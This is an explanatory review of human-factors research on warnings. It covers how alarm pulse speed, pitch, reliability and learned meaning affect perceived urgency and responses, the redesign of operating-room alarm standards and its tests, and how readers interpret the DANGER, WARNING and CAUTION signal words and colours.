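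So pulse speed has a small effect of its own, but it may have little to do with feeling urgency. Suied and colleagues suggest that the ear takes repeated brief samples of a sound, and that faster pulses give it more chances to detect something. The timing fits this explanation. People who were only watching responded to the slow sound after about 300 milliseconds, just as its second pulse was due, so they must have decided to press before they could hear how slow it was.

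Suied and colleagues acknowledge that a gap of 10 milliseconds in response time may seem too small to matter, but argue that it could grow when people are busier. After they removed unusually slow responses, the gap was 15 milliseconds during tracking and 6 during watching. In the second group, it was 11 milliseconds during tracking and 2 during watching. Suied and colleagues expect a faster sound to help more in a real emergency, when people would have a heavier workload and would also have to choose what to do.

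That is a reasonable guess, but it extends a trend from only two levels of workload. The trend also disappears in the first group when the slow responses are left in, because the gap is then 10 milliseconds at both levels. If we take the trend at face value, the gap grew by about 1 millisecond for every 10 milliseconds that the tracking task added to response times. At that rate, a workload that delayed people by a full second would widen the gap by about a tenth of a second, in which the car would travel three metres. That would be useful, but no one has shown that the trend continues that far.

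Removing the slow responses also removes the ones that matter most for safety, because a lapse of attention can be dangerous, while an average delay of a few milliseconds rarely is. A third experiment, with thirteen new people, compared five evenly spaced pulses with five unevenly spaced ones. Listeners rated the two sounds about equally urgent (0.49 and 0.47) and typically responded to them about equally fast. But of roughly 3,900 responses, 118 to the even sound and 80 to the uneven one were unusually slow or otherwise far from the average. Suied and colleagues think the uneven pulses broke the listeners' expectations and caught their attention when it had wandered. They suggest using irregular timing to rouse inattentive drivers.

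Shorter gaps in the Virginia Tech experiment raised perceived urgency without speeding up responses, and irregular timing seemed to prevent lapses without raising perceived urgency. A manufacturer that wants quick responses should therefore measure them directly, because urgency ratings do not reliably predict them.

### Doing something after the alarm

In all these experiments, people only had to show that they had heard a sound. A pilot or an operator must also work out what is wrong and deal with it. Edworthy and colleagues came closer to this in a second experiment, where people had to do an addition task when they heard a warning. The urgency of the warning either matched the difficulty of the task or did not. In a mismatch, a very urgent sound might introduce an easy task, or a mild sound might introduce a hard one.

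People again responded fastest to the most urgent warnings. In some conditions, they also performed worse the more the warning and the task were mismatched. This links performance to the match itself, not just to the urgency of the sound, which is evidence Patterson lacked in 1982. It is still a limited test of his idea, because hard sums are not dangerous and the harm did not appear in every condition.

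If the result carries over to real work, making every warning sound as urgent as possible would be a mistake. A person who rushes to deal with a minor fault might start a few milliseconds sooner but then do the job less well.

### What an alarm has come to mean

People who work with alarms learn what each one stands for, and this can change how urgent it seems. In one experiment by Burt and colleagues, people changed how they ranked the urgency of three sounds after the researchers linked the sounds to situations of different urgency.

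Guillaume and colleagues also use learned associations to explain why Edworthy's rules worked less well for real military aircraft alarms than for artificial sequences. The real alarms that alternated between two pitches seemed much more urgent than the rest, which may be partly because French police cars and fire engines use two alternating tones.

Learning probably explains only part of the loss of accuracy. Ten of the 35 real alarms were continuous sounds with no pulses, so the rule about speed could not apply to them. The real alarms also varied in a less orderly way than the artificial ones, so some accuracy would likely have been lost even among listeners who recognised none of them. But these differences would not easily explain why alarms that sounded alike differed greatly in urgency.

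Guillaume and colleagues conclude that designers should pay more attention to the link between an alarm and its cause. One option is an auditory icon, a sound that resembles what it represents, such as running water for a leak. People can guess its cause more easily than that of an abstract sound, but they must learn to treat it as an alarm because it does not suggest danger in daily life. Abstract pulses can convey urgency from the start, but people must learn what causes them.

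The sounds of the five alarms in the CH-146 Griffon, a Canadian military helicopter, were not matched to their causes. For *Perceived Urgency Of Non-Verbal Auditory Alarms In The CH146 Griffon Helicopter*, Arrabito, Mondor and Kent played the alarms to 25 Griffon pilots and 50 non-pilots. Each person heard every alarm ten times and rated its urgency from 0 to 100 by sound alone.

The alarm for the emergency locator transmitter, a beacon that helps rescuers find an aircraft, seemed the most urgent. The alarm for low rotor speed came second, and the one for an incoming radio call came third. The alarms for an encrypted radio message and for descending below a preset altitude seemed the least urgent and did not differ significantly. The alarm for a radio call therefore seemed more urgent than the one for flying dangerously low. In 1982, Patterson had criticised the same kind of error in airliners.

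The pilots also ranked the five situations by urgency in a questionnaire. For each alarm, Arrabito and colleagues checked whether pilots who considered its situation more urgent also rated its sound higher, and found no significant correlation. They conclude that the alarms match their situations poorly. The order of the ratings supports this better than the correlations, which are weak evidence because they compare pilots with each other for one alarm at a time. If all 25 pilots agreed that low rotor speed was the most urgent situation and that its alarm sounded the most urgent, the match would be perfect but there would be no correlation to find.

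#### Does training make the sound unimportant?

The Griffon results also bear on a dispute about trained users. One view is that pitch and speed hardly matter once people know their alarms. An anaesthetist learns that the tone of a pulse oximeter, which tracks the oxygen in a patient's blood, falls in pitch as the patient gets worse, so a lower pitch becomes more alarming to the anaesthetist, whatever an untrained person would think. On this view, we can learn little about professionals from students' urgency ratings, and the time designers spend adjusting pulses would be better spent on training.

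Alarms tend to sound when people are attending to something else, which is when they have the most trouble recognizing what a learned sound means. In experiments where people listen to one voice and ignore another, they usually notice if the ignored voice changes from a man's to a woman's, but they miss most of what it says. People can detect simple physical features with little attention, but they need more to understand meaning. A busy pilot may therefore hear that a sound is fast and high-pitched before working out which alarm it is. If the sound is slow and mild, the pilot may not attend to it at all, and training in what it means won't help.

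The Griffon ratings fit this reply, since pilots and non-pilots did not differ significantly even though the pilots knew the alarms. But everyone was told to judge only the sound, so the pilots may have set aside what they knew. They were also not flying at the time. Burt and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they recorded brain activity during the tracking task. The recordings showed that attention differed both with how urgent the sounds seemed and with how urgent their assigned situations were, which suggests that neither side of the dispute is wholly right.

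Settling the dispute would require an experiment on trained people under a heavy workload, with some alarms whose sound agrees with their learned meaning and some whose sound conflicts with it. Designers of new alarms can match the sound to the hazard without waiting for the result, because matching takes little effort and lets trained users rely on either the sound or its learned meaning. The choice is harder with old equipment, where a better-matched sound would force experienced people to unlearn the one they know.

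### When most alarms are false

An alarm that is usually wrong will become less effective, even if its urgency matches the hazard and people understand it. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that very sensitive detectors often produce mostly false warnings, even with strict thresholds, because the dangerous conditions are rare.

Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of faults and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong. If one check in a thousand involves a fault, 100,000 checks will include 100 faults and produce 99 true alarms. The other 99,900 checks will produce 999 false alarms. Alarm reliability, the share of alarms that are true, is only 9 per cent.

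People tend to answer fewer alarms when more of them are false. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About 90 per cent of the students answered a share of the alarms roughly equal to the share that were true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10 per cent answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

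Probability matching gives poor results if people cannot tell true alarms from false ones, even though it feels sensible. Someone who matches answers a random share p of alarms, where p is the share that are true. They correctly answer a true alarm in p × p of cases and correctly ignore a false one in (1 − p) × (1 − p) of cases. If p is 0.75, that gives 0.5625 + 0.0625, or 62.5 per cent correct, while answering every alarm would give 75 per cent. If p is 0.25, matching again gives 62.5 per cent, while ignoring every alarm would give 75 per cent.

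Ignoring every alarm is the better rule only if both kinds of error are equally bad. If p is the probability that an alarm is true, M is the harm from missing a true alarm, and F is the harm from answering a false one, answering is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. When one alarm in four is true, answering all of them is worthwhile if a miss does more than three times the harm of a wasted response. Missing an engine fire warning does far more harm than that, but missing a routine message may not.

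Experience with an alarm teaches people roughly how likely it is to signal a real hazard, but not how much harm the hazard could cause, because the worst outcomes are rare. An urgent sound can indicate that the potential harm is severe, which gives people a reason to keep responding to an unreliable alarm.

To test whether more urgent alarms get faster and better responses, Bliss and his colleagues varied both the urgency and the reliability of alarms. The low-urgency alarm combined a green light with a mild sound from an airliner cockpit, the medium one used a yellow light with a more urgent sound, and the high one used a red light with the most urgent sound. Bliss (1993) reports in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, his dissertation on the experiment, that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task "modestly but significantly" changed how often, how fast and how accurately people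 responded. Most people still matched their responses to the reliability of the alarms.

Because the colours changed along with the sounds, it is impossible to tell how much of this modest effect came from the sounds. Some students may have known that red means danger. If true and false alarms sound equally urgent, a more urgent sound will also bring more responses to both. The extra responses are worthwhile for a fire alarm but waste time for a minor fault, and after too many wasted responses people may learn to ignore the urgent sound as well.

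Averages complicate the evidence for matching because they can hide large differences between people. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged faulty containers. Depending on the group, 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the alarms were true. The students practised with the alarm and then saw its record, so they knew how reliable it was. They earned points for correct decisions and lost the same number for wrong ones.

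In the three groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, the average response rates looked like probability matching, but only 16 of the 35 students answered some alarms and ignored others. Another 16 ignored at least nine alarms out of ten, and 3 answered nearly all of them. The students who mixed their responses generally answered a larger share of alarms than were true. When half the alarms were true, for instance, they answered 66 per cent. In the two groups with more reliable alarms, 16 of 21 students answered nearly every alarm.

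One operator may catch nearly all of the true alarms and another almost none, so averages can mislead designers about how individual operators will respond. Bliss saw far fewer of these extreme responders in 1995. His later review of his own experiments, cited by Manzey and colleagues, suggests why such figures vary. When people could check whether an alarm was true, at most 12 per cent responded in an all-or-nothing way, but when they could not, as many as 52 per cent did.

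In a second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students ignored far fewer alarms when they could compare the alarm with the underlying data before deciding, although checking took time away from another task. The benefit remained when checking took more effort, but it depended on how much other work the students had to do at the same time. Getty and colleagues had found that unreliable alarms also affect how quickly people respond. According to Manzey and colleagues, most responses in that experiment were quick as long as at least 39 per cent of the warnings were true, but people became clearly slower when only 25 per cent were. The effect of such a drop in reliability could easily outweigh the 10 milliseconds that Suied and colleagues gained by tripling the speed of an alarm's pulses.

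## Operating-room alarms that sound wrong for their hazard

An anaesthetist has to watch a patient and several machines at once, and each machine has its own alarms, many of them false. In 2003 a psychologist and an anaesthetist in Canada published a test of whether such alarms sound as urgent as the hazards they signal. In their test, the alarm on a warming blower sounded far more urgent than the highest-priority alarm on a patient monitor.

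### Thirteen alarms and eleven students

The two researchers recorded 13 alarms in hospitals in Halifax, Nova Scotia, removed the background noise and made them equally loud. Eleven psychology students, who did not know what the alarms meant, heard each one eight times after a practice round and rated its urgency from 1 to 10. The inter-onset intervals below follow from the pulse and gap lengths the researchers measured.

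| Alarm | Fundamental frequency (hertz) | Inter-onset interval (milliseconds) | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming blower, overheating | 2,600 | 235 | 8.8 |
| Whistle on anaesthetic machine | 3,600 falling to 3,300 | continuous | 7.8 |
| Fluid warmer, overheating | 3,360 | 1,800 | 7.7 |
| Hewlett-Packard monitor, high priority | 2,900 | 1,000 | 7.1 |
| Electrosurgical unit, no ground connection | 1,046 | 1,000 | 6.6 |
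| Infusion pump, general alarm | 2,800 | 400 | 5.8 |
| Hewlett-Packard monitor, low priority | 500 | 2,150 | 4.9 |
| Hewlett-Packard monitor, medium priority | 500 | 2,250 | 4.5 |
| Datex monitor, high priority | 524 to 990 | mostly 150 | 3.6 |
| Dräger monitor, medium priority | 850 to 1,009 | no gaps | 3.1 |
| Dräger monitor, high priority | 1,275 to 1,008 | no gaps | 3.1 |
| Datex monitor, medium priority | 524 to 990 | 200 | 3.1 |
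| Datex monitor, information only | 250 to 525 | 1,150 | 2.7 |

The researchers considered the alarm on the blower, which warms patients with heated air, to have little immediate clinical importance, but it got the highest urgency rating. The Datex monitor's alarm for a highly urgent situation got 3.6.

The five equipment alarms averaged 7.3 and the eight monitor alarms 4.0. The researchers found this surprising, but an equipment fault can be as dangerous as a change in the patient. For example, the whistle sounds when the oxygen supply fails, and an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current, can burn a patient if its ground connection is missing. The Griffon pilots ranked their situations by real urgency, but nobody in this study did that for the 13 operating-room situations. The evidence of a mismatch is therefore stronger for particular alarms, such as the blower's,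 than for equipment alarms as a group.

Pitch explains most of the ratings, and more than speed does. All five alarms above 2,500 hertz scored 5.8 or more, and seven of the eight below 1,300 scored less than 5. The Datex high-priority alarm has faster pulses than the blower, but the blower has a higher pitch and more pulses. With the exponents that Hellier and colleagues measured, these differences should roughly cancel out and make the two alarms feel about equally urgent, but the students rated them more than five points apart. One likely reason is that the blower repeats a single piercing tone, while the Datex alarm climbs through five notes and sounds like part of a tune.

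Among the high-pitched alarms, speed and repetition seem to have made a difference. The infusion pump's alarm is slightly higher in pitch than the blower's, but it has only two pulses to the blower's fifteen, and it scored three points lower.

### Priority levels that sound alike

The manufacturers of the Datex, Dräger and Hewlett-Packard monitors had each graded their alarms by priority. For two of the three monitors, the students' ratings did not differ significantly between any of the priority levels.

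Listeners rated the three Datex alarms in the right order of urgency, but only about half a point apart. With so few listeners, a difference had to exceed two points to be statistically significant, so there may be a small real difference, but it would be of little use to a busy anaesthetist. The levels differ mainly in their number of pulses (two, three or ten), so a listener may have to wait for the alarm to finish before knowing how urgent it is. None of the fundamental frequencies is above 990 hertz.

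Dräger's high-priority and medium-priority alarms received practically identical urgency ratings. The high-priority alarm starts at 1,275 hertz and the medium-priority one at 850, a difference that should make the first about 16 per cent more urgent by Hellier's exponent for pitch. But the high-priority alarm's pulses also take longer to reach full strength, about 100 milliseconds compared with 60, which makes a sound less urgent, and both alarms end on almost the same note.

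Hewlett-Packard's high-priority alarm was the only one that stood out from the rest of its set. The low- and medium-priority alarms both have a fundamental frequency of 500 hertz and pulse about once every two seconds, with the medium one very slightly slower. The high-priority alarm has a pitch of 2,900 hertz and pulses twice as fast.

The students had only the sound to judge, so their ratings show what each alarm conveys to someone who has not learned its meaning. The ratings don't show how an anaesthetist would respond during an operation. Playing the alarms at equal loudness also removed a real cue, since some machines are louder than others. Pilots and non-pilots in the Griffon study gave similar ratings, which is some reason to think that anaesthetists would have agreed with the students about the sounds alone.

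The designers may even have wanted low ratings from novices. The Datex alarms followed an international standard of the time, ISO 9703-2, which was meant to produce sounds that trained staff would recognise at once but that would not usually make other people anxious. Students without clinical knowledge are a fair stand-in for patients and relatives, so their rating of 3.6 counts as a success on the second aim. But the three levels were presumably not meant to sound alike.

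It is hard to design an alarm that conveys urgency without causing anxiety. In *Urgency Analysis of Audible Alarms in the Operating Room* (Bennett, McNeer and Leider, 2011), 21 music technology students rated alarms for urgency, anxiety, severity and how strongly they drew attention. The other three ratings together accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the urgency ratings, so a sound that makes staff hurry will probably worry a patient who is awake to hear it.

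### Why the old melodies were hard to learn

ISO 9703-2 marked priority by the speed and number of notes. *Auditory Displays in Healthcare*, an article from the user-experience association UXPA, describes three slow notes for medium priority, and three fast notes followed by two more for high. The standard also limited the fundamental frequency to between 150 and 1,000 hertz, which helps explain why the Datex alarms seemed so mild.

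The main standard today is IEC 60601-1-8, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its first edition (IEC, 2003) has a table of "attributes of perceived urgency". The 2006 and 2012 versions specified a short melody for each of eight kinds of problem. According to Bennett and colleagues, the melody became longer and faster for an emergency and played more than once.

In theory, a trained nurse could hear both the problem and its priority in the same few notes, but in practice the melodies were too similar. *Re-Sounding Alarms* points out that they shared the same rhythm, tone quality and starting note, and all stayed within an octave. Listeners often confused the melody for a heart problem, which began C, E, G, with the one for temperature, which began C, D, E.

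The same article collects results from several tests. Fewer than 30 per cent of undergraduates could identify the alarms of a widely used set after training. In other studies, nurses identified 39 per cent of alarms and anaesthetists 33 per cent. Only 2 of 14 nurses in a further study learned to identify every alarm in a standard set, and nurses did significantly worse when alarms overlapped. *Capturing the attentional response to clinical auditory alarms* reports that the committee adopted the melodies without first trying them on users. It also describes a test in which only one of 22 medical professionals managed two perfect rounds in a row.

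Using one melody to signal both the problem and its priority may also have made the priorities less clear, because the notes that identify a problem affect how urgent it feels. Bennett's students found the emergency alarm for heart problems the most urgent in the set, although all the emergency alarms had the same priority.

### One sound for the priority and another for the problem

In 2020 the IEC amended the standard to split the alarm signal into two sounds. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020) defines the first, an auditory pointer, which attracts attention, indicates the priority and helps people locate the device. The second, an auditory icon, suggests the kind of problem. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) describes the icons in *Alarm Sounds Review* (2018), which it posted so that others could test the draft sounds. The table compares the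 icons with the old melodies as Bennett and colleagues list them, where 1 is the first note of the scale and 8 is the same note an octave higher.

| Problem | Old melody | New icon |
|---|---|---|
| Heart and circulation | 1–3–5 | heartbeat |
| Artificial perfusion (pumping blood by machine) | 1–sharp 4–1 | bubbling water |
| Ventilation | 1–6–4 | one breath in and out |
| Oxygen | 8–7–6 | irregular dripping |
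| Temperature | 1–2–3 | whistling kettle |
| Drugs and fluids | 8–2–5 | shaken pill bottle |
| Power or equipment failure | 8–1–1 | motor that starts and then cuts out |

The pointers follow the laboratory rules fairly closely. *Capturing the attentional response* describes a high-priority pointer with two groups of five 50-millisecond pulses and a fundamental of 440 hertz. The medium-priority pointer is an octave lower and has longer, slower pulses. Each priority level uses the same pointer for every problem, so changing the icon no longer changes the priority signal.

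The amendment also ties each priority to what staff should do with their current work. They should expect to interrupt it for a high-priority alarm and re-plan it for a medium-priority one, while a low-priority alarm only requires planning for later. The IEC regards a priority as "improperly assigned" if a low-priority alarm needs quick action or a high-priority one can wait. Patterson found the same two errors in aircraft. A well-designed pointer cannot prevent them, because the manufacturer still decides which pointer each alarm condition gets.

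Manufacturers do not have to follow the standard, though they usually want to show that they do. They can also claim compliance using their own alarms if these outperform the recommended ones in the standard's tests. By 2025, few manufacturers seemed to have switched to the new sounds.

### Testing the icons

*The Recognizability and Localizability of Auditory Alarms*, by Edworthy, Reid and McDougall, reports an early comparison in the design process, in which auditory icons were the easiest alarms to recognise. Two other kinds, based on the rhythms of words and on simple acoustic metaphors, also did better than the old melodies.

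*Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios* (Edworthy, Talbot and Martin, 2025) reports the latest test, which used icons in a simulated emergency. Online, 83 volunteers averaging 20 years old did a memory task, pressing a key whenever a letter matched the one two places earlier. While they did this, alarms for breathing, oxygen and a technical fault went off repeatedly over about four minutes, and the volunteers had to click on the one they had heard. Half the conditions used three icons from the new standard, and the rest used three variants of the old general alarm, a five-note pattern.

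People who heard icons identified about 10.7 alarms correctly on average, compared with 9.6 for those who heard tones. If these are averages per scenario, which had 12 alarms, they come to about 89 and 80 per cent. People also responded faster to icons, in about 2.9 seconds compared with 3.6 for tones. Performance on the memory task did not differ significantly between the two kinds of sound.

The 0.7-second advantage is about seventy times the time Suied and colleagues saved with faster pulses, although the tasks are very different. Choosing between three alarms takes far longer than pressing a bar at any sound, so a clearer sound can save more time.

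The icons' meaning may not have produced the gain. Some volunteers learned the sounds by the names of the problems, while others learned them as "first", "second" and "third". A sound of breathing has no natural connection with the word "first", yet the volunteers who learned the icons by number did just as well, with 10.9 correct answers compared with 10.5. The icons may have done better mostly because a breath, a bubbling noise and a stalling motor sound so different from one another, whereas two of the tonal alarms began with the same three notes at the same speed.

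None of the volunteers were clinicians, and the experiment used only three alarms, far fewer than a hospital has. Edworthy and colleagues expect the advantage to grow with more alarms, which is plausible given how badly people learned the eight melodies. Edworthy also led the research behind the 2020 sounds and sits on the committee for the next edition, so a replication by another group would be valuable. The volunteers only had to identify the alarm, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new sounds convey priority.

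### Testing the pointers

*Capturing the attentional response* describes a more direct test of priority, with an awkward result. In a laboratory in Portugal, 29 young adults watched a silent travel documentary while a pulse oximeter's beep repeated in their headphones. One sound in ten was instead a single pulse from a priority pointer, high-priority in one session and medium-priority in the other. The researchers recorded two brain responses that follow an unexpected sound within about a third of a second. The first, mismatch negativity, occurs when the brain registers a change, even if the person is not listening. The second, P3a, reflects attention shifting towards the sound.

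The researchers expected the high-priority pulse to produce the larger brain responses, but the medium-priority pulse did. Its mismatch negativity averaged 2.49 microvolts, compared with 1.79 for the high-priority pulse, and its P3a averaged 2.02, compared with 1.12. Another 27 students then pressed one key for high priority and another for medium. They responded to the medium-priority pulse in 611 milliseconds and to the high-priority one in 674. With the complete pointers, the gap shrank to 36 milliseconds, but responses to medium priority were still faster, even though the high-priority pointer was considerably louder.

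These responses depend on how much a sound stands out from what came before, so the background may explain the reversal. The energy of the oximeter's beep centres on 1,450 hertz, very close to the high-priority pulse at 1,526 hertz and much further from the medium-priority pulse at 825 hertz. The medium-priority pulse also lasted three times as long, which gave people more sound to detect and identify. With a lower-pitched background, the high-priority pulse might have produced the stronger response.

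The result still matters because this kind of beep is common in operating rooms. A designer who raises an alarm's pitch to make it sound more urgent could bring it closer to the sounds that staff hear all day. The students did not rate urgency, so the high-priority pointer may still have felt more urgent to them even though they identified it more slowly.

In *Improved pointer in auditory alarms enhances response accuracy*, Shin, Grant and colleagues (2025) tried to make the pointer carry more information. Their alarms began and ended with a heartbeat, and the pointer in between showed whether blood pressure was rising or falling and whether the change was moderate or severe. The researchers compared their earlier two-note design with a new one that had a rougher sound and a quick slide between notes.

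While putting pegs into a board, 26 clinicians and 19 students identified 80 per cent of the alarms with the earlier pointer and 90 per cent with the new one. Response times did not change significantly. Clinicians took about 5.4 seconds to respond and students 4.7. Shin and colleagues suggest that clinicians are more cautious because they are used to real consequences. The result shows that a pointer can carry more information without slowing people down, but the new pointer differed from the earlier one in several ways, so it is unclear which change helped.

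### Softer alarms in Zurich

In the largest recent change in a working hospital, Philips, a major maker of patient monitors, made its familiar beeps less harsh instead of replacing them with the new icons. It softened the low- and medium-priority alarms most and tried to keep the high-priority ones attention-grabbing. It did not change the conditions that set off an alarm.

Two papers report on the introduction of these sounds at the University Hospital Zurich: *User-Centered Redesign of Monitoring Alarms* (Hunn, Nöthiger and colleagues, 2025) and *Anesthesia Providers' Perspectives on the Redesigned Philips Acoustic Alarm System* (Gasciauskaite, Senn and colleagues, 2026). Both draw on the same study, so they are not independent evidence. They describe the same 90 anaesthesia staff who took part between January and March 2024, 77 of whom returned between August and October, and they share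 an ethics reference and several authors. The first paper gives the test results and ratings, and the second analyses the same people's written answers to open questions.

Seventy-seven staff heard nine alarms, three from each priority level, and identified the level of each. They were tested with the old sounds and again about four months after the hospital had switched to the new ones. Correct answers rose from 81.4 to 89.0 per cent for high-priority alarms, but fell from 81.1 to 62.0 per cent for medium priority and from 95.2 to 87.5 per cent for low priority. In total, staff made 98 mistakes with the old sounds and 143 with the new ones, though this overall change was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

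Seventy-one per cent of staff preferred the new sounds. Their average rating for how pleasant the alarms were rose from 2.27 to 2.78 on a four-point scale, but their rating for how well the alarms worked fell from 3.00 to 2.85.

The redesign seems to have moved the medium-priority alarm too close to the low one. Staff mistook medium for low more often after the change, but they recognized high-priority alarms better. Their comments changed in the same way. Gasciauskaite and colleagues report that staff mostly had trouble telling medium from high before the switch, and low from medium afterwards. Remarks about telling alarms apart rose from 10 to 32 per cent of the suggestions for change. The 2026 paper concludes that the new sounds did not improve recognition of priority, which fits the overall results but leaves out the gain for high-priority alarms.

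That gain matters because missing an emergency is the worst of these errors. But someone who mistakes a medium-priority alarm for a low-priority one may put off dealing with a problem that needs attention soon. Hunn and colleagues note that the monitor also shows the priority in colour and text, which lowers the risk for anyone who looks at it.

Familiarity may explain part of the decline, since half the staff had at least five years' experience in the job but only a few months with the new sounds. But recognition of high-priority alarms improved, so lack of practice cannot explain the whole decline. No comparison group kept the old alarms, and the test used a laptop's loudspeakers with recorded operating-room noise. It measured whether staff knew the levels, not how they responded to patients.

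### Knowing the problem or feeling its urgency

The new icons mainly identify the problem, while the Philips redesign concentrated on priority. When Gasciauskaite and colleagues asked staff what they expected from an alarm, the most common answer by far was that it should get their attention. Staff mentioned priority in 18 comments before the switch and 15 after it, and identifying the problem in 14 before and 12 after. These counts suggest that clinicians care about the two almost equally.

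Such comments are a weak guide to what would help, because people tend to ask for better versions of what they know. Staff who have only heard beeps for low, medium and high priority are unlikely to ask for an alarm that sounds like a kettle. Gasciauskaite and colleagues make the same point and warn against relying on users' wishes alone.

There is a practical case for designing alarms primarily to identify the problem. According to Edworthy and colleagues, most devices play one general alarm for everything and repeat it after a minute or so. A clinician who hears it a second time cannot tell whether the first problem has continued or a new one has begun. If the second alarm identified oxygen as the problem, the clinician would know which had happened, and one who knew the patient could often judge the urgency too. A nurse looking after several beds would benefit even more, because the monitor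 may be out of sight.

An alarm needs to do more than get people's attention. *Evaluation of the Characteristics and Machine Learning-Based Identification Accuracy* cites a 2017 survey of incidents and near misses involving problems with alarms on monitors and other equipment. The alarm had sounded in about 40 per cent of them. This figure does not distinguish between alarms that staff failed to hear, mistook for something else or thought could wait.

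In the first second or two of an alarm, urgency matters more than what is wrong, because someone with busy hands has to decide whether to stop. An anaesthetist standing next to the monitor can then read what is wrong. The tests that Shin and colleagues review are consistent with this. In the first tests, people did about as well with icons alone as with icons and pointers, but in later tests pointers helped people who were doing several things at once.

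An icon also covers too wide a range of hazards to replace a priority signal. The same heartbeat sound could indicate a slightly fast pulse or a stopped heart, so an anaesthetist who recognised it instantly would still not know whether to respond immediately.

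## Signal words, voices and colours

A printed label has only a word, a colour and a few lines of text to convey how serious a hazard is. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) covers such labels for products in its standard Z535.4, whose current edition dates from 2023. Each label has a coloured panel with a signal word in capitals, often next to a triangle with an exclamation mark. The message below describes the hazard, what it could do to someone and how to avoid it.

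| Signal word | Panel | If nobody avoids the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| DANGER | white letters on red | death or serious injury will result |
| WARNING | black letters on orange | death or serious injury could result |
| CAUTION | black letters on yellow | minor or moderate injury could result |

DANGER and WARNING refer to the same injuries and differ only in how likely they are, while WARNING and CAUTION differ in how bad the injury could be. None of the words indicates how soon the harm would come. A slow poison that is certain to kill would get DANGER on its bottle, although a medical alarm for harm that slow would have a low priority. Leaving out timing makes sense for a label because people can read it before they go near the hazard, whereas an alarm usually sounds once something has gone wrong.

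According to In Compliance Magazine's *Designing Effective Product Safety Labels*, ANSI and its international counterpart, ISO, use the three words and colours in the same way. In 2024 ANSI added a part to the series for safety information in electronic media.

### The levels that readers can tell apart

In an experiment that combined the three words with four background colours, readers on average ranked the words in the official order, with DANGER as the most hazardous, WARNING as intermediate and CAUTION as the least. They also rated the backgrounds as increasingly hazardous from white through yellow and orange to red. But readers agreed most about DANGER, especially on red. They disagreed slightly but significantly about how WARNING compared with CAUTION, and hardly agreed on which colours suited those two words.

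Young, Frantz and colleagues (2002), in *Safety Signs & Labels*, drew on a wider set of rating studies, several of them by the psychologist Michael Wogalter, and concluded more harshly that people commonly fail to perceive consistent or meaningful differences between the three words. They add that red may be the only colour people interpret consistently. NHTSA ran focus groups while writing rules for airbag labels, and rejected the idea that consumers distinguish WARNING from CAUTION at all. Griffith and Leonard, in *Association of colors with warning signal words*, collected responses from 261 college students and found little support for the official pairings of words and colours. They also note that the standards bodies had not based their choice of colours on experiments.

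These results are compatible, because averages can fall in the right order even when many individuals see no difference. Readers reliably recognise a red DANGER as the top level. The standard separates an orange WARNING from a yellow CAUTION, but many readers don't, probably because the two words mean much the same in ordinary English.

Uncertainty about the difference between WARNING and CAUTION is a problem because the official meaning changes most between these two words, from a possible death to a minor injury. Aircraft cockpits mostly use two warning colours, red and amber, but merging WARNING with CAUTION on products would put lethal hazards and small cuts at the same level. A manufacturer that wants people to know a hazard could kill them should therefore say so in the message. There is some evidence that such details matter. When 178 people briefly saw warning signs and rated the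 hazard by magnitude estimation, their ratings depended significantly on the kind of hazard and on how explicit the picture and text were.

The triangle with the exclamation mark may add little to how hazardous a sign seems. In a test with 135 people, hazard ratings did not differ significantly between signs with and without it, although in a later test that asked about severity, ratings were higher with the symbol.

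Most of these readers were students, who may not be the people at greatest risk. To check whether other people interpret the words the same way, researchers asked 298 schoolchildren, 70 undergraduates, 98 older people and 135 non-native speakers of English to rate 43 possible signal words by how careful they would be after seeing each one. The order of the words was consistent across all the groups, and the children generally gave higher ratings than the undergraduates.

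However, the children and the non-native speakers often left certain words blank. Blank answers aren't counted in an average, so the agreement is mainly among people who thought they knew the words. The researchers drew up a short list of words that at least 95 per cent of the youngest children understood, but used a threshold of 80 per cent for non-native speakers. Someone who doesn't know the word on a label has to rely on its colour or on a picture.

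### When the word and the colour disagree

The colour of a signal word changes how serious it seems, even to readers who understand the word. When 30 undergraduates rated signal words printed in different colours, red made the words seem most hazardous, followed by orange, black, green and blue. DEADLY seemed less hazardous in green than in red. A company that prints its warnings in green to match its packaging therefore weakens them, and would do better with black. Printing CAUTION in red for a minor hazard presumably makes the hazard seem larger than it is.

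About one man in twelve of European descent has some form of red-green colour blindness and may confuse red, orange and yellow. The standard's white letters on a dark panel should help these readers recognise DANGER. WARNING and CAUTION both have black letters on a lighter panel, so a colour-blind reader may have only the words to tell them apart, and people with normal colour vision find those two words hard to rank.

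### Whether people obey the label

Far fewer researchers have observed what people do in response to warnings. Young and colleagues reviewed the studies that allowed a comparison of ANSI-style warnings with plainer ones and found no reliable benefit from the ANSI style. Young and Frantz both sat on the committee that writes the standard.

In the largest study, 4,620 people approached a building with a scaffold in front of its doors. A sign asking them to use the centre door made more of them avoid the hazard, but a coloured CAUTION panel and a symbol worked no better than black text on white. Among 420 racquetball players, 10 per cent wore eye protection after a sign went up, whether it was plain or ANSI-style.

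Ratings can be badly misleading. In one experiment, 37 people mixed what they thought were chemicals. Afterwards, they rated their likelihood of wearing gloves and goggles at 88 out of 100 for a sign with an orange WARNING panel and 69 for the same words in plain black. They believed the format would affect them, but it couldn't have, because nobody had looked at either sign before starting to mix.

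People may notice a label without reading it. In another experiment, 82 of 84 people removed an orange WARNING label that was holding a filing cabinet shut, but only 14 loaded the bottom drawer first as instructed. Ten of those 14 had not read any of the label, so at most four did so because of it. An earlier experiment with a plainer label found up to 53 per cent compliance, but the tasks differed too much to compare the two formats fairly.

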